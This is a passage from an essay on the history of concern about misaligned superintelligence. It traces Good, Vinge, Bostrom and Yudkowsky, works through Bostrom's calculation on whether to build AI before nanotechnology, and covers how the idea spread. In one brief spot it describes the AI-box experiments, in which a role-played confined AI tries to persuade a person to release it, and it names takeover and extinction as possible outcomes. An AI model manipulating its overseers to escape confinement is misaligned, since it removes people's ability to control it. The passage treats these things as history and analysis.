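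A year after Wiener's book, the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines and so set off an intelligence explosion. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge, the writer who later persuaded Yudkowsky to work towards the Singularity, quoted this passage in his 1993 talk. He said that such a machine would be no more a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits, and named human extinction as a possible outcome.

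Yudkowsky therefore didn't originate the worry, and in 1998 he was arguing against Bostrom's version of it. He contributed sustained work on the problem, to which Turing, Wiener and Good had each given a few sentences or pages. In 2001 he wrote a book-length account of how someone might build an AI that wants its makers to correct it, and he had an institute where he could continue that work.

Bostrom put the case in academic form in his 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He granted that a superintelligence could do better than people at ethics, to the extent that ethics consists of reasoning. But its designers would choose its original motives, and it could just as well have the sole aim of making paperclips. If they gave it a friendly aim, it would keep that aim, for the same reason that a true friend doesn't try to become someone who wants to hurt you. Bostrom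 also suggested asking the machine how people would judge an outcome if they had more time, memory and intelligence. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, published the next year, rests on a similar idea.

By then each man was drawing on the other's subject, and worry over misaligned AI had reached philosophy partly through the web pages of Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer. Bostrom cites *Creating Friendly AI* for his claim that the top goal should be "friendliness". He also mentions Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments, in which a person playing a confined AI tries to talk another person into releasing it. Two of the paper's ten references are to Yudkowsky. None is to Turing, Wiener or Good, even though Bostrom repeats Good's remark about the last invention almost word for word.

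Bostrom's conclusion shows how little the worry implied delay at first. He argued that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect them from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, they would have to survive both dangers. Let *n* be the risk from nanotechnology, *a* the risk from AI if people build it now, and *b* the risk from AI if they prepare for longer:

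chance of surviving if AI comes first = 1 − a

chance of surviving if nanotechnology comes first = (1 − n) × (1 − b)

Suppose the risk from nanotechnology (n) is 10 percent, and the risk from AI is 50 percent whether it comes first (a) or second (b). The chance of survival is then 50 percent if AI comes first and 45 percent if nanotechnology does. But if further preparation lowers b to 30 percent, waiting to build AI raises the chance of survival to 63 percent. Bostrom's advice to build AI first is therefore right only if delay makes AI little or no safer. Yudkowsky had made the same argument about the order of the two technologies when he expected superintelligence to be good, and the argument was evidently still in use when both men thought superintelligence might not be good.

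### How the worry spread

Yudkowsky's influence on the AI safety community is much easier to show than his role in the origin of the idea. Collier, who rejects his conclusions, calls him "inarguably the founder of the field" and thinks that most people who work on AI safety probably do so because of him in some way. Carlsmith writes that he first became worried through Yudkowsky and like-minded people. According to Garfinkel, "Death with Dignity" alarmed many readers although it contained no substantial new argument, which suggests that they were responding to Yudkowsky himself as well as to his arguments.

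Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much larger audience. Garfinkel describes its case for AI risk as a somewhat developed and adjusted version of Yudkowsky's. That understates Bostrom's contribution, since he had separated intelligence from motivation years before Yudkowsky did. But the book discusses coherent extrapolated volition at length and credits Yudkowsky with it, so the two clearly influenced each other.

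Holden Karnofsky, who later led the foundation Open Philanthropy and made it a major funder of AI safety, at first publicly dismissed the worry about misaligned AI. He then changed his mind and published an account of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel counts this as evidence of Karnofsky's good judgment, because moving towards a view one has dismissed takes some humility. By the same standard, Yudkowsky deserves some credit for moving towards Bostrom's view between 2000 and 2002.

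Yudkowsky, who warned that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, also helped persuade others to build it. In 2010, according to the Indian newspaper DT Next, he introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major funder. Thiel also gave Yudkowsky's institute some of its early funding. Sam Altman has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI". In the 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they look back on some of these effects "with ambivalence or regret".

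It is harder to establish how things would have gone without Yudkowsky. Habryka guessed that there would probably be no AI alignment community. He made a similar claim about that community's habit of forecasting with explicit probabilities, but gave Yudkowsky less credit after another commenter pointed to Hanson's 1990s papers on betting markets and Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on expert judgment. Yudkowsky may also deserve less credit for AI safety, since Bostrom already had the main distinction in 1998, though nobody else had founded an institute to work on the problem.

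His influence makes it harder to treat the number of worried people as evidence. A hundred people who worry because they trust Yudkowsky add very little to his own opinion. People who have examined the arguments and disagree with him but still worry are better evidence. Garfinkel put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a few percent, and still called that extremely high. Collier takes the danger of AI takeover seriously but rejects most of Yudkowsky's reasons for being certain of extinction. People can evidently worry about misaligned AI without accepting his forecasts, though not with his level of confidence.

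### How Yudkowsky has told the story since 2023

Yudkowsky's recent accounts are short. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* introduces MIRI as the first organized group to say that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, that this would matter enormously, and that making it help people might be hard. This description fits the institute only after it took up Friendly AI. Its plan in July 2000 was different because the founders then assumed that a smarter machine would be a more moral one, as MIRI admitted in a 2024 statement.

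On the book's website, Yudkowsky says of his past only that he at first hoped to create AI quickly and later recognized that alignment "didn't come free". He doesn't mention that he had a theory of why the problem didn't exist, and had defended it against Bostrom for months. Without that, a reader might conclude that he had just overlooked or underestimated a technical problem.

Calling the young Yudkowsky an "accelerationist" further confuses the history. Many people who use the word today trust markets and technical progress to produce good results, and a few at the extreme, as Carlsmith notes, seem willing to side with whatever turns out to be strongest. Yudkowsky shared their hurry, but he trusted any sufficiently intelligent mind to discover moral truth and obey it.

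On the same web page, Yudkowsky also answers one of his old arguments, although he doesn't present it that way. In 1998 he argued to Bostrom against delay because 150,000 people die every day. He now says that a rogue superintelligence would kill "exactly the same people", and everyone else. He thinks the sick have better prospects with ordinary medical research, narrow AI tools, and preserving their brains until doctors can revive them. He adds that nobody has asked sick people whether they want to endanger their families for a chance at a cure.

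For a dying person who cares only about survival, hurrying to build superintelligence is better than waiting if the chance that it would provide a cure and not kill everyone is greater than the chance that an alternative, such as brain preservation, would work in time. If those chances are 1 percent and 5 percent, waiting is better. If the first is 50 percent instead, hurrying is better for that person, though perhaps not for anyone else. Yudkowsky is sure that the first chance is tiny, so waiting seems obviously better to him. He is probably too optimistic about the alternatives, since nobody has ever revived a preserved human brain.

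Yudkowsky still holds the hope behind his old argument. He and Soares write that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own.
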